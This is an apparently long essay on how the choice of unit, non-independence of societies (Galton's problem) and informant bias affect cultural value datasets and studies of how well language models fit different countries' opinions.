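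So an entry in one column of Pulotu describes the majority, while an entry in another may describe a minority. Researchers who have read the rules can allow for this. Somebody who sees only the word "Christian" can't tell the Kédang from a people with no Muslims at all. For Pulotu's purpose, which is to study how religions change across a whole family of cultures, the loss is probably small. It would matter much more if a developer used the same table to decide how a chatbot should advise a Kédang Muslim about food for a funeral. The remedy would be to store the share of people in each religion, or at least a note that the group is divided. (This application to AI is an inference, since Watts and colleagues designed Pulotu for research on religion.)

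A definition also determines who gets no entry. Watts and colleagues left out Java and Bali because Islam and Hinduism had changed them long before anyone wrote a detailed ethnography. That makes sense in a study of traditional religion, but it excludes the Javanese, the most numerous Austronesian-speaking people in the world.

### Countries and languages in AI datasets

Most AI datasets use the country as the unit, mainly because surveys and reference works are already sorted by country. NormAd, which Rao, Yerukola and colleagues released in 2024, is a typical example. It contains roughly 2,600 stories about etiquette in 75 countries, based on notes from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian reference site. In each story, someone follows a rule of etiquette, breaks it, or does something the rule doesn't cover.

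Rao and colleagues varied how much help a model gets in judging the behaviour in each story. They gave it the rule itself, a more general value, or little more than the country's name. A model given the rule only has to apply it, but even then the best model they tested got fewer than 82% of the stories right, compared with over 95% for people. When a model has only the country's name, it also has to supply the rule, and this version of the test assumes that the country has a single rule.

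That is a fair assumption for only some etiquette. A made-up item might describe a host in Indonesia serving pork at a wedding. Most Indonesians are Muslim, so an annotator would reasonably mark this unacceptable. But the Toba Batak are mostly Christian, and pork is a normal dish at their weddings. A country can also be too small a unit. People eat with the right hand across much of South Asia and the Middle East, so a dataset that lists this rule separately for a dozen countries has recorded one norm a dozen times.

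Language is another common choice of unit. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested what happens when a prompt's language is the only clue to where the user comes from. They prompted six models, three from Google and three from OpenAI, in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. They asked each model to imagine surveying random people on a topic and write out their answers, rather than give its own opinion. Another model marked each answer as for or against, which gave a percentage in favour for every topic. They correlated these percentages with real ones from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart.

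Rystrøm and colleagues had to decide whose percentages to use, and calculated the correlation for several reference groups. These included the population of a single country, such as Denmark or the United States; everyone in the surveys who speaks the language; and all respondents worldwide, weighted. The country and language groups nearly coincide for Danish, but not for Portuguese, because Portugal and Brazil have distinct patterns of values. If a developer pooled those two countries in proportion to population, Brazil would dominate, since it has around twenty times as many people. Rystrøm and colleagues treat Dutch as belonging mainly to one country, but it is also the language of more than six million Belgians.

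Rystrøm and colleagues found that how American the models appeared depended on the language used. In each language, they compared a model's fit to American values with its fit to the values of countries where that language is native. All six models leaned towards the United States in English, five did in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese. These models are now old, so the counts may not hold for current ones, but the comparison still shows that a model's result can depend on which population it is compared with.

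It also shows that some of these comparisons can barely distinguish one country from another. Most pairs of countries in the study correlated with each other at between 0.7 and 0.95, while the highest correlation between any model and any population was only about 0.4. Suppose a model correlates at 0.4 with one country, and that country correlates at 0.9 with a second. If the model is related to the second country only through the first, their expected correlation is 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.36. Noise could easily hide a gap of 0.04, and Rystrøm and colleagues found that the models gave less consistent answers than resampled groups of people.

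But people in two countries can think differently even when the countries' answers are highly correlated. If 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% of people in one country accept five practices, and 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80% accept them in another, the correlation is a perfect 1, because acceptance of every practice is 30 points higher in the second country. Yet three of the practices have majority support in the second country and none does in the first. A cultural alignment score based on correlation would treat the two countries as identical.

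Rystrøm and colleagues themselves suspect that the national level may be too simple, and suggest looking at several levels at once.

### Is a country a poor proxy for a culture?

In *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) pooled 558 studies that had used the value framework of the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede. They estimated that about 80% of the variation in values lay within countries rather than between them, which is the favorite figure of critics of national units. They concluded that a country is often a poor proxy for a culture, and that it may make more sense to speak of the cultures of professions or social classes.

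Minkov and Hofstede (2012) came to nearly the opposite view in *Is National Culture a Meaningful Concept?* They used a clustering procedure to group 299 regions in 28 countries by each region's average answers to questions about values. The regions overwhelmingly grouped with others in the same country, even when neighbouring countries had a good deal in common, such as Malaysia and Indonesia, or Mexico and Guatemala. If national borders were culturally meaningless, regions near a border should often have grouped with regions on the other side.

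A small example shows how these findings are compatible. People in two countries of equal size answer one yes-or-no question, whether children should always obey their parents. In the first country 72% say yes, and in the second 28% do. For a yes-or-no question, the variance in a group is the share who say yes multiplied by the share who say no.

- Within each country, the variance is 0.72 × 0.28, or about 0.20.
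- In the two countries combined, half of the people say yes, so the variance is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25.
- The part within countries is therefore 0.20 out of 0.25, or roughly 80%.

The split matches the one Taras and colleagues found, yet the countries are 44 percentage points apart, and most people in one disagree with most people in the other. People are also more alike within a country than across the two. Two people picked at random from the same country give the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with about 40% for two people from different countries.

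Suppose each country is divided into regions, and agreement ranges from 65 to 79% across the regions of the first country and from 21 to 35% across those of the second. A clustering procedure will put every region in the right country, because averaging over thousands of people has removed the individual differences that made up most of the variance. Minkov and Hofstede compared averages, while Taras and colleagues studied how much individuals differ.

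The 80% figure probably also makes countries look like worse units than they are. People answer survey questions a little carelessly and might answer differently next week. That noise counts as variation within a country, but it isn't cultural, and grouping people differently wouldn't remove it.

Whether a country is a poor proxy therefore depends on the alternative. Dividing a country by region or religion will gain very little if most of the variation lies between siblings and next-door neighbours. But if the variation follows a group difference that the dataset could have recorded, as food rules in Indonesia often follow religion, the dataset should record it. The World Values Survey asks respondents about their religion, age and education, so a developer can check this for each question before choosing a unit. A question can keep a single national entry if the country's religious groups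 answer it alike, but it needs several if they differ sharply.

### From countries to people

Another mistake with country-level data, called the ecological fallacy, is to assume that a relationship found between countries also holds between the people in them. Pollet, Tybur and colleagues describe the study that made the term well known in *What Can Cross-cultural Correlations Teach Us About Human Nature?* In 1950 William Robinson used US census data to show that states with more immigrants had higher literacy, even though immigrants were less likely to be literate than people born in the country. Immigrants may have tended to settle in states where literacy was already high, perhaps because there was more work.

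The strength of a relationship, like its direction, can change when the comparison is between individuals instead of countries. Pollet and colleagues cite research on whether people who live with more infectious disease are less outgoing. Across countries, average extraversion correlated at −0.59 with the prevalence of parasites. Across individuals, extraversion correlated at −0.06 with how prone to infection people thought they were. The studies measured exposure to disease differently, which may explain some of the drop, but nobody could have worked out the individual correlation from the national one.

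The relationship between income and meat eating may also vary by country. People in richer countries eat more meat on average, and in Gabon people with higher incomes eat more bushmeat. In Pollet and colleagues' figures for Britain, however, the poorest fifth of households ate about 4% more meat per person than the richest fifth.

An AI developer could easily commit the fallacy. Suppose a value dataset shows that people in richer countries are more accepting of divorce. The developer then has a model play a wealthy person from a poorer country and expects the character to approve of divorce. The dataset doesn't support that expectation because it doesn't show how wealthy and poor people differ within the country. To find out, the developer would have to go back to the individual survey responses.

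A country-level entry can support more modest uses. If it comes from a representative survey, it can show what share of a country's adults gave each answer. Over many questions, such entries can also help show whether a model's answers resemble one country's more than another's, if the difference is larger than the variation between repeated runs of the same model. For some rules, the country is the right unit because a government makes them. The legal drinking age and the dates of public holidays, for example, are officially the same for the Kédang and the Toba Batak.

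Using a national entry to advise an individual is harder to justify. When a chatbot knows only a user's country, the national majority may be the best available guess. In the example above, guessing that someone from the first country thinks children should always obey would be wrong for 28% of people there. If the user then mentions a religion or a home region, the chatbot should rely on that instead of the national entry, because it is better information.

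## Galton's problem: societies are not independent cases

A dataset of 60 countries contains fewer than 60 independent pieces of evidence. Argentina and Uruguay, for example, share a border, a language and a Spanish colonial past, so someone who knows how Argentines answer a survey learns rather little from Uruguayans' answers. Anthropologists have argued about how to count such cases since the 1889 meeting where Tylor presented his paper.

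### Tylor's customs and Galton's objection

In *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions*, Tylor tabulated the marriage customs of about 350 peoples and looked for "adhesions", customs that occur together more often than chance would explain. One custom was avoidance, where a husband and his wife's parents may not look at or speak to each other. Another was naming a parent after a child, as when the Bechuana of southern Africa called the missionary Robert Moffat Ra-Mary, father of Mary.

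In 53 of Tylor's 350 societies, or about 15%, husbands avoided their wives' relatives. Slightly more than 30 societies named parents after children. If the two customs were unrelated, about 15% of the second group, or four or five societies, should have had both. Tylor calculated four and found 14. He also expected naming parents after children to coincide 11 times with husbands living with the wife's family, and found that it did 22 times.

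Tylor also used the method to make a prediction. Australian husbands took their wives home with them but strictly avoided their mothers-in-law, so he suspected that couples there had until recently lived with the wife's family. He wrote to Alfred Howitt, the leading authority on Aboriginal Australia, who investigated and sent back evidence that Tylor was right.

According to *Does Mr. Galton Still Have a Problem?* (Eff, 2001), Tylor took his adhesions as signs of a general evolution from institutions centred on the mother's line to ones centred on the father's. Francis Galton, a statistician on the panel, replied that societies can also resemble each other because they borrowed a custom or inherited it from the same ancestors. Tylor could not draw any conclusion about evolution unless he ruled that out.

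Suppose ten of the 14 societies with both avoidance and child-based names had split off from a single people who happened to have both customs. Tylor would have had five independent cases instead of 14, which is much weaker evidence that the two customs are connected.

### Descent, borrowing and environment

Common descent can make societies similar even when they are far apart. Tonga and Tuvalu lie more than 1,500 kilometres apart but inherited similar languages and customs from one Polynesian population (Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson, 2023, *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*). Colonisation has similar effects, and South American countries still resemble Spain and Portugal because of it.

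Borrowing requires contact but not common ancestry. Neighbours trade, intermarry and listen to the same preachers, so a custom can pass between peoples whose languages are unrelated.

Neighbours also live in similar surroundings, which can make them alike even when neither has copied the other. For example, economists have used the rugged terrain of both Zambia and Tanzania to explain part of the similarity in their economic development.

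A shared environment poses a different problem from descent or borrowing, because it can produce independent cases. If six neighbouring desert peoples each invented a rule about sharing wells because water was scarce, they are six cases supporting the theory that water scarcity produces such rules. But if all six also keep camels, a careless researcher could conclude that keeping camels produces the rules. Researchers can't tell from a map alone whether neighbours share a rule because of environment, borrowing or descent, since neighbours usually share a climate, have contact with each other and often have common ancestors.

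Linguists face the same problem. *Computational Typology* (2025) discusses an apparent link between a language's number of speakers and its number of distinct sounds. Languages with few speakers and languages with few sounds are both common in Oceania and the Americas, so a few regional histories could produce the whole pattern. Moran, McCloy and Wright argued in 2012 that the link is a statistical artefact.

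### How much information 60 countries carry

The effective sample size is the number of independent cases that would carry as much information as the related cases in the sample. It has a simple formula when the cases fall into clusters of equal size.

1. If n countries are independent and a variable has variance σ², the variance of their average is σ²/n.
2. Now suppose the countries come in clusters of m, and any two in the same cluster correlate at r. Each country has m − 1 relatives, and the variance of the average rises to (σ²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)r).
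3. Independent countries would give an equally uncertain average if there were n / (1 + (m − 1)r) of them.

For 60 countries in ten clusters of six, with r = 0.5, this gives 60 / (1 + 5 × 0.5), or about 17.

The loss is usually smaller when a researcher tests whether two variables are associated. Related countries exaggerate the evidence for an association only if they resemble each other on both variables, so the product of the two within-cluster correlations replaces r. If both correlations are 0.5, the product is 0.25, and the 60 countries carry as much information as about 27 independent ones. If one of the variables doesn't cluster at all, the product is zero and all 60 count as independent.

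| Correlation within clusters | Effective number, for an average | Effective number, for an association between two variables that both cluster this strongly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.2 | 30 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 17 | 27 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 14 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |

With 60 independent countries, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.25 to pass the usual 5% significance test, compared with 0.38 for 27 countries. A researcher who treats the clustered countries as 60 independent ones will use the lower threshold and find a "significant" correlation between two unrelated variables about 19% of the time instead of 5%.

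Real clusters differ in size and overlap, so these numbers are only a rough guide. Related cases also don't always inflate a correlation. In the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, agriculture correlates at 0.457 with political organisation above the level of the community. In 1969, Murdock and White thought that a good part of this correlation probably arose because the two spread together. But in a footnote added in 2002, White reported that the correlation averages 0.527 in subsamples of more widely spaced societies, so shared history may have masked part of the relationship. He still advised researchers to assume a smaller sample when they test for significance, because duplicated cases make even a correct estimate look too certain.

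### Choosing societies that are far apart

The simplest remedy is to leave out closely related societies, so Murdock and White took only one society from each of their areas. They also excluded Europe's main colonial powers, reasoning that the peoples those powers had governed would already reflect their cultures to some degree.

They then measured how well this had worked. They arranged the 186 societies in a line that zigzags across the world, placing each one, as far as possible, between the two it most resembled. They compared pairs of societies on language, economy, political organisation and rule of descent, scoring each trait 0 for a match, 1 for a partial match and 2 for a complete difference. The total would have averaged 5.80 for random pairs, but it averaged 4.18 for societies next to each other in the line, so these were still clearly too similar.

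Murdock and White then compared societies two places apart, three places apart and so on. Resemblance first fell to about chance level at three places in political organisation and at four in economy, but lasted until nine in language. A sample free of noticeable historical influence would therefore have only about 20 societies, which they considered too few for reliable correlations. They settled for 186 and accepted that spacing could reduce the problem but not remove it.

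Eff later checked 1,700 of the variables coded for these societies. He used Moran's I, a statistic that is positive when societies close to each other tend to fall on the same side of the average. At a threshold that would flag about 10% of the variables by chance, 44% clustered by distance and 43% by language. Clustering varied widely by subject. All the variables on adolescent initiation ceremonies clustered by distance, but only 12% of those on parental acceptance and control did. It therefore makes more sense to check for Galton's problem in the variables being studied than in the sample as a whole.

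### Building the links into the analysis

The other remedies keep the related societies and change the statistics. In network autocorrelation regression, a researcher records how closely each society is linked to every other, for example by distance or language. For each society, the researcher averages the outcome across related societies, weighting closer ones more heavily, and adds that average to the regression as a predictor. The estimated effects of the other variables then reflect only what this average doesn't already predict.

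Neighbouring societies' outcomes help to predict each other, so estimation needs special methods. *Galton's Problem as network autocorrelation* (1984) introduced two such methods and compared them with ordinary regression on simulated data and two published studies. Both methods did far better than ordinary regression when the links between societies were moderate or strong.

Phylogenetic methods come from biology, where related species pose the same difficulty. Researchers start with a family tree, usually of languages, and mark the customs of each society at the tips of its branches. In one common version, they estimate where on the tree two customs appeared or disappeared, and test whether changes in one tend to accompany changes in the other. If an ancestral people adopted both customs and passed them on to ten descendants, the method counts roughly one joint change instead of ten cases.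 *Computational Typology* uses a tree of this kind to test supposed universals of language. A plain tree represents inheritance well, but it can't represent customs that one people borrowed from another.

Claessens and colleagues use models that can handle both. They measure geographic proximity by the distance between countries. For linguistic proximity, they take every pair of languages spoken in two countries, score how closely the languages are related on a global tree, and average the scores according to how many people speak each one:

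proximity = Σ Σ (share speaking language j in the first country) × (share speaking language k in the second) × (closeness of j and k)

Suppose everyone in one country speaks the same language. In a second country, half the people speak a language whose closeness to the first country's is 0.8, and the other half speak an unrelated one. The proximity of the two countries is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4.

The model then gives each country its own adjustment, on the assumption that close countries have similar ones. In a tutorial, Claessens demonstrates this on simulated data for 36 wealthy countries. In data with strong geographic clustering, an ordinary regression gives a slope of 0.55. Once the model allows for distance, the slope falls to 0.32, with a 95% interval from −0.13 to 0.74. In a second dataset, with clustering by language, the slope falls only from 0.38 to 0.30, with an interval from −0.04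 to 0.63.

Claessens writes that the relationship in the second dataset "goes away", which seems too strong. The estimate is only slightly smaller than before, but it is more uncertain, and its range now just includes zero.

### The problem in studies of countries

Claessens and colleagues asked whether Galton's problem affects comparisons of modern countries, which are common in economics and psychology. They first measured how strongly countries cluster by geography and shared ancestry. These two factors often explained more than half of the differences between countries on several measures of economic development and on two broad dimensions of values in the World Values Survey. Ancestry alone accounted for about half of the variation in how traditional or secular countries are, and about 80% of the variation in how much they emphasize survival or self-expression.

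Next, they reviewed 100 highly cited articles, half on economic development and half on cultural values, and recorded all 4,308 cross-national analyses in them. At least one attempt to control for links between countries appeared in 42% of the development articles but only 8% of the values articles. Among individual analyses, the estimated rates were 5% for development and 1% for values. The rates showed no sign of improving over time. Values articles in more prestigious journals were less likely to include a control.

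They then simulated data for 236 countries and territories in which two variables clustered but had no direct relationship. A sound test should find a relationship in about 5% of such datasets. The table shows how often each method found one when both variables clustered strongly.

| Method | Clustering by geography | Clustering by ancestry |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 77% | 36% |
| Latitude or longitude | Over 50% | Little change |
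| Language family | Over 50% | 32% |
| Continent | 35% | Little change |
| Average of the predictor within 2,000 km | 6% | Little change |
| Model with geographic proximity | 23% | Still produces false positives |
| Model with linguistic proximity | Still produces false positives | No excess of false positives |

Controlling for the average within 2,000 kilometres looks best for geography, but it too often misses real relationships. The model with geographic proximity was better at detecting them, although its 23% error rate is still high. A model with both kinds of proximity did as well as the better single-proximity model in each column. Controlling for continent or language family works poorly because countries within each group are still related to different degrees.

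The 77% figure is a worst case. It requires geography to explain 80% of the variation in both variables, but Claessens and colleagues estimate that it explains only about 20% of the variation in survival values. The 36% figure is more relevant to survival values, which cluster by ancestry about as strongly as that case requires. A researcher who correlated them with another inherited but unrelated trait would still wrongly find a relationship about a third of the time.

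Finally, Claessens and colleagues reanalysed 12 published correlations, six on development and six on values. All had been statistically significant, and the team had reproduced them from available data. After they controlled for proximity, the estimates usually shrank, sometimes by half, and six of the 12 (four on development and two on values) were compatible with no relationship.

Claessens and colleagues don't say this refutes the original papers. They mostly reanalysed the first and simplest correlation in each, and many of the papers also ran more elaborate tests. A sample of twelve is also too small to estimate how much of the literature would fail. But the reanalysis makes it hard to argue that Galton's problem affects only small traditional societies.

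### Why no correction should be automatic

The psychologist Plamen Akaliyski objected that researchers should not control for links between countries by default. Claessens and colleagues welcomed the discussion but replied that he had misread parts of their argument and overstated the dangers. *Non-Independence of Nations* (2025, in print 2026) takes the objection further by separating three issues that people often treat as one.

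Ordinary confounding occurs when some variable, such as wealth, affects both things that a researcher is comparing. Strictly, Galton's problem is a special case of confounding in which the common cause is shared ancestry or the joint spread of two traits. Countries may also resemble each other in ways that don't bias the estimate but make it look more precise than it is. According to *Non-Independence of Nations*, controlling for links between countries by default may remove a bias, improve precision, change nothing, reduce precision or introduce a new bias.

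It may seem odd that a control could do harm. Suppose that empires spread schools along with their languages, and that schooling made people more tolerant of divorce. A model that removes everything countries share through language will remove much of the effect of schooling too. Or suppose a researcher measures closeness by present-day alliances, and that countries ally partly because they are rich and partly because their values match. Comparing only countries with similar alliances can then create a connection between wealth and values where there was none. (Both examples are invented.)

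The two sides are closer than the exchange suggests. Claessens and colleagues also ask researchers to state their causal assumptions and choose controls that fit them. The two sides still disagree about what to do when nobody has a good causal model, which is the usual situation. It is probably sensible then to report the result with and without the correction, so that readers can see whether the conclusion depends on it.

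### Sixty-six countries and a language model

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) compared eight models with the latest round of the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and territories. For each of 144 questions, the models had to write out what percentage of people would choose each answer. The paper's cultural alignment score measures how far a model's answers would have to move along the response scale to match a country's, with 1 being a perfect match.

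Liu and colleagues don't adjust for links between countries, so applying Galton's problem to their results is an inference. How much the problem matters depends on what someone wants to claim.

Galton's problem hardly affects a description of one country. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.79 against Egypt, where more than 1,000 people answered the survey. People in Jordan and Libya gave similar answers, but the score would describe the model's fit to Egypt just as well if nobody had surveyed those two countries. A different prompt might change the score, but that is a separate issue.

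Averages over countries are more sensitive. Liu and colleagues suggest that average human opinion is a plausible target for models, and judge each model by whether it is closer to a country's opinions than that average is. Twelve of the 66 questionnaires were in Spanish only and seven in Arabic only. If every country counts equally, Spanish-speaking Latin America makes up 18% of "average human opinion" and India makes up 1.5%.

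Suppose 70% of people in each of the 12 Spanish-speaking countries agree with some statement, and 40% agree in each of the other 54 countries. The average across countries is about 45%, but counting the 12 as a single entry lowers it to between 40 and 41%. Which average is right depends on its purpose, so no statistical correction can settle the question. Someone who wants the opinion of the average person should weight countries by population, while someone who wants to give each cultural tradition equal weight should count related countries as a single entry.

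This may partly explain why Liu and colleagues class Chile as under-aligned even though its score with DeepSeek-R1, 0.89, is one of the highest. Their reason is that average human opinion is even closer to Chile's, but that average includes 11 other Spanish-speaking countries, which pull it towards Chile if they answer alike. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same thing happens with Slovakia and Mongolia, and neither has nearly as many closely related countries in the survey.

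Explanations of why models match some countries better than others are the most vulnerable to Galton's problem. Liu and colleagues found that models tended to do well with the United States, Canada and Chile and badly with Egypt, Libya and Myanmar. They suggest the reason may be the abundance of English and Spanish text online. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) quantifies this kind of explanation by comparing GPT-4's error rate for each country-language pair with that language's share of websites.

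But all the Spanish-speaking countries have the same value for the share of websites in Spanish. Its correlation within the cluster is exactly 1, so the product in the formula equals the correlation of the outcome. If the models' scores for the 12 countries correlate at 0.5, the 12 count as 12 / (1 + 11 × 0.5), or about two independent countries. Good scores for both Chile and Uruguay are therefore not much better evidence for the theory than a good score for Chile alone. Any other feature that Spanish-speaking countries share, such as a Catholic past, would fit the same scores.

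Liu and colleagues describe the regional pattern in their results as a rough grouping based on "our intuition about regions". A proximity model would test this pattern better, and could show whether the amount of online text still predicts a model's score when related countries are not counted as independent cases.

*Clash of Languages* (2026) is an example of a more cautious analysis. It tests whether shifts in models' political neutrality between prompt languages follow the values of the people who speak those languages. For this test, it combines 66 countries into 16 languages, weighted by native speakers. Sixteen is closer than 66 to the number of cases available for a question about languages. The paper finds no clear relationship, but it describes the test as underpowered and does not conclude that no relationship exists.

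Repeated experiments can also inflate the count. Liu and colleagues report that prompting models in a country's own language improved the match in over 82% of 240 cases. Those cases combine eight models, three baseline prompts and ten countries, three of which are Spanish-speaking. Liu and colleagues also found that the models' answers resembled one another, perhaps because developers train them on similar text, so the models aren't independent either. The improvement may well be real, since it appears in most of the languages they tried, but a claim about languages in general would rest on a sample of only eight.

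Liu and colleagues' Spanish results support the same conclusion. Prompting a model in Spanish sometimes moved it towards the average of Spanish-speaking countries rather than the one country the researchers were targeting.

### Is a norm universal?

A claim that every society holds some norm is unusual because a single reliable counterexample refutes it, whether or not that society is related to others in the sample. Dependence between societies matters only for the confirming cases.

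Suppose coders find a norm in all 60 societies of a sample. If the societies are independent, a researcher can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all societies lack the norm. If the 60 societies carry only as much information as 17 independent ones, that limit rises to about 16%.

The 60 societies that Curry and colleagues used are widely spread, so finding respect for property in 54 of them is reasonable evidence that the norm is very common. It is weaker evidence for their theory that the norm exists because it solves a problem of cooperation. All humans have common ancestors, and missionaries had reached many of these peoples before ethnographers did. Either could produce the same result. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to see whether societies gain or lose the norm as their problems of cooperation change, which a table with one row per society can't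 show.

Even if all 66 countries in a survey disapprove of something, it may not be safe for AI developers to make the same kind of claim and have a model treat the disapproval as universal. The survey has separate rows for Hong Kong, Macau, Taiwan and China, and for Great Britain and Northern Ireland. It includes few of the small societies that ethnographers wrote about, where an exception might be most likely to turn up.

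### Testing on countries the model hasn't seen

A developer who trains a model on some countries and tests it on others wants to know whether it has learned something general. Galton's problem can make this test too easy. A model trained on Argentina's answers will probably do well on Uruguay's, even if it has only learned to repeat Argentina's.

*DVMap* (2026) reports an experiment of this type. Models trained on ten countries to predict people's answers from personal details were tested on unseen countries, including Nigeria and Pakistan. Accuracy improved by 2.8 to 16.2% over the untrained versions, depending on model size. The paper concludes that values depend largely on demographic characteristics shared across borders, and less on the country itself.

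The gains appeared in every country tested, which is encouraging, but beating an untrained model doesn't show where the gains came from. A harder test would compare the trained model with a simple rule that copies the answers of the most similar training country. If the model can't beat that rule, it may have learned nothing about demographics that applies to other countries. Developers could also hold out each cluster in turn, such as the Spanish-speaking or Arabic-speaking countries, so that a model tested on Uruguay has seen no Spanish-speaking country in training. The scores would probably be lower, but they would better indicate how the model will do in places unlike any in its training data. These suggestions follow from the anthropological work and are not findings about *DVMap*.

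### Datasets that share a source

Datasets, like countries, may not be independent of one another. Many of the studies that find models fit some countries badly rely on the same interviews, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than a reader would naturally assume.

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the World Values Survey a widely adopted benchmark for this purpose and uses one question from it. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) uses ten questions from that survey and its European counterpart. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) uses 101 of the World Values Survey's questions and lists four earlier AI papers that also drew on it. Rystrøm and colleagues used the combined surveys as their "ground truth". Liu and colleagues, *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, and *Clash of Languages*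 also draw on these surveys, bringing the total to seven studies.

All of these papers state where their data come from, but it is an inference that their agreement counts for less because of those sources. If Egyptians were reluctant to tell an interviewer what they thought about religion, every study that used their answers would have the same error, and so would every model trained on them. As a rough estimate from the formula for clusters, if the errors that seven studies take from their human data correlate at 0.8, the seven protect against such errors about as well as 1.2 independent studies would.

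Using the same survey makes it easier for researchers to check the prompts, models and calculations in one another's studies. But testing more models on the same answers won't show whether those answers were wrong. Researchers would have to ask the people again, preferably with a different method, to find that out.

Copying is harder to spot when datasets come from the web. NormAd's stories are based on the Cultural Atlas, and if another developer has a model collect etiquette rules online, the model may well find pages that repeat the Atlas. The two datasets would then agree about how guests behave in some country because both drew on the same source. Developers could guard against this by storing the original source of every entry, so that anyone comparing two datasets could count the sources behind a rule instead of the number of times it appears.

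## Informants, observers and annotators as sources of bias

Every coded norm begins with one person telling or showing something to another, and either of them can distort it. An informant may not know the answer, may want to be polite, or may benefit from a particular version. An observer may see what a theory predicts, misunderstand the language or leave too soon. Even when neither makes a mistake, the observer may have asked people whose views differ from everyone else's. These problems need different remedies. For example, asking an informant again may correct a slip of memory, but a sample made up only of chiefs can only be corrected by asking other people.

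In AI datasets, the annotator is often both informant and observer. Someone who writes down how guests should behave in her country belongs to the group whose norms she is recording.

### What informants get wrong

Bernard, Killworth and colleagues (1984), in *The Problem of Informant Accuracy*, reviewed studies that compared people's reports with records or direct observation. They concluded that about half of what informants report is probably wrong in some way. That figure combines reports on subjects as different as phone calls, doctors' visits and childcare, and most of the studies tested memory for behaviour, not knowledge of norms. For someone building a value dataset, the direction of the errors is more useful than the overall error rate.

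When people misreport their own behaviour, their errors often lean towards what they think they should have done. After the 1976 US presidential election, researchers checked people's answers against voting records. Only 27 (2%) of the 1,417 people who had registered and voted said they hadn't voted, but 217 (29%) of the 736 who had done neither said they had. In a study of Scottish Gaelic speakers, people exaggerated how much Gaelic they spoke with their spouses and children. Some also claimed never to discuss local affairs in Gaelic, although the researcher had heard them do it.

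Public facts are easier for informants to report than private ones. Community leaders in rural Mexico agreed on when their towns got electricity, and they were right. They agreed very little on what share of the townspeople usually ate eggs, which they couldn't observe in public.

The anthropologists Roy D'Andrade and Richard Shweder had an explanation for much of this. People don't store a full record of events, so when someone asks them about the past, they partly rebuild it from their ideas of what normally goes with what. If that is right, an informant may be a poor witness to behaviour but a fairly good one to norms, because the norm is what fills the gaps. (This is an inference, and Bernard and colleagues did not test it.)

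Even then, the answer depends on who asks and how. In the early 1930s, the sociologist Richard LaPiere drove across the United States with a Chinese couple. All 184 restaurants they visited served them, and only one of 67 hotels turned them away. LaPiere later wrote to the same businesses to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, and 92% of the replies said no. The replies may have reflected a norm that staff didn't enforce on a polite couple at the door. Or the replies may have come from different people than those who served the couple.

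### Mead and Freeman in Samoa

The best-known dispute about an ethnographer's reliability concerns Margaret Mead. She went to American Samoa in 1925 to test the psychologist G. Stanley Hall's theory that adolescence is inevitably stressful, according to *Falsification and Fieldwork in Recent American Anthropology* (1998). Her bestseller *Coming of Age in Samoa* described growing up there as fairly easy, partly because Samoans were relaxed about sex before marriage. In 1983, after Mead's death, the anthropologist Derek Freeman argued in a book that she had got Samoa badly wrong and that Samoans valued virginity highly.

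Freeman thought he had found the cause four years later, when he obtained an interview with an elderly Samoan woman, Fa'apua'a Fa'amū. She said that she and a friend had joked with Mead about their private lives. Freeman concluded that Mead had believed the jokes and built her account on them, and he argued this in a second book in 1999. According to Skeptic magazine, he said privately afterwards that the interview was the most significant moment of his life.

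Later research has weakened Freeman's case considerably. Shankman (2013), in *The “Fateful Hoaxing” of Margaret Mead*, went back to the three interviews with Fa'apua'a that Freeman relied on. CU Boulder's *Margaret Mead’s good name, redeemed* reports that the full transcripts undercut the hoaxing story, and that Freeman had picked out the passages that supported it. Fa'apua'a was a friend of Mead's and not one of her informants, so it is hard to see how her jokes could have been the source of Mead's book.

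Mead still seems to have been wrong about Samoa in some respects, even though the claim that she was hoaxed does not hold up. Konner (2010), in *Review of Freeman on Mead*, writes that several talented ethnographers had already found and corrected her mistakes, and that Freeman summarised their work well.

Freeman blamed an informant, but other sources of bias could explain much of the disagreement. Mead had gone to test a theory, and Freeman was just as committed to showing that she was wrong. Mead worked mainly with girls and young women on the island of Ta'ū, while Freeman, who worked in Western Samoa from 1940 onwards, relied a good deal on senior men. Chiefs and teenage girls could easily give different accounts of teenage sex without anyone lying. Someone building an AI dataset with one row for Samoa would have to choose between these accounts, and the dataset probably wouldn't record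 that choice.

### Scoring the sources

Raoul Naroll, who had defined the cultunit, also proposed a way to look for bias across many ethnographies without settling each dispute separately. He called it data quality control, in a 1962 book of that title, and took the idea from factories, where inspectors test samples of a product for signs that something is wrong with the production line. The method has four steps:

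1. Score each source on the conditions in which its author worked.
2. Code the trait of interest as usual.
3. Test whether the scores predict the coded trait.
4. If they do, control for them statistically before claiming that the trait is related to anything else.

*Data Quality Control and Library Research on Political Parties* (Janda, 1970) lists the six control factors Naroll used. Their extension to annotators, in the right-hand column of the table, is an inference and not part of Naroll's method.

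| Control factor | Question about an ethnographer | Possible question about an annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Case reports | Did the author collect specific cases? | Can the annotator describe an occasion when the rule applied? |
| Participation | Did the author watch and take part? | Has the annotator attended this kind of event? |
| Length of stay | How long was the author there? | How long has the annotator lived there, and how recently? |
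| Language | Did the author know the local language? | Is the item in a language the annotator uses at home? |
| Role | Was the author a scientist, missionary or official? | Is the annotator a student, a paid worker or a community elder? |
| Explicitness | Does the report state the trait, or must a coder infer it? | Does the label answer the question directly? |

In a study of cultural stress, Naroll tested whether ethnographers' reports on 37 societies varied with their training and how long they stayed. Ethnographers who stayed longer were more likely to report that people blamed misfortunes on witchcraft, but he found no evidence that professional social scientists were more trustworthy than missionaries.

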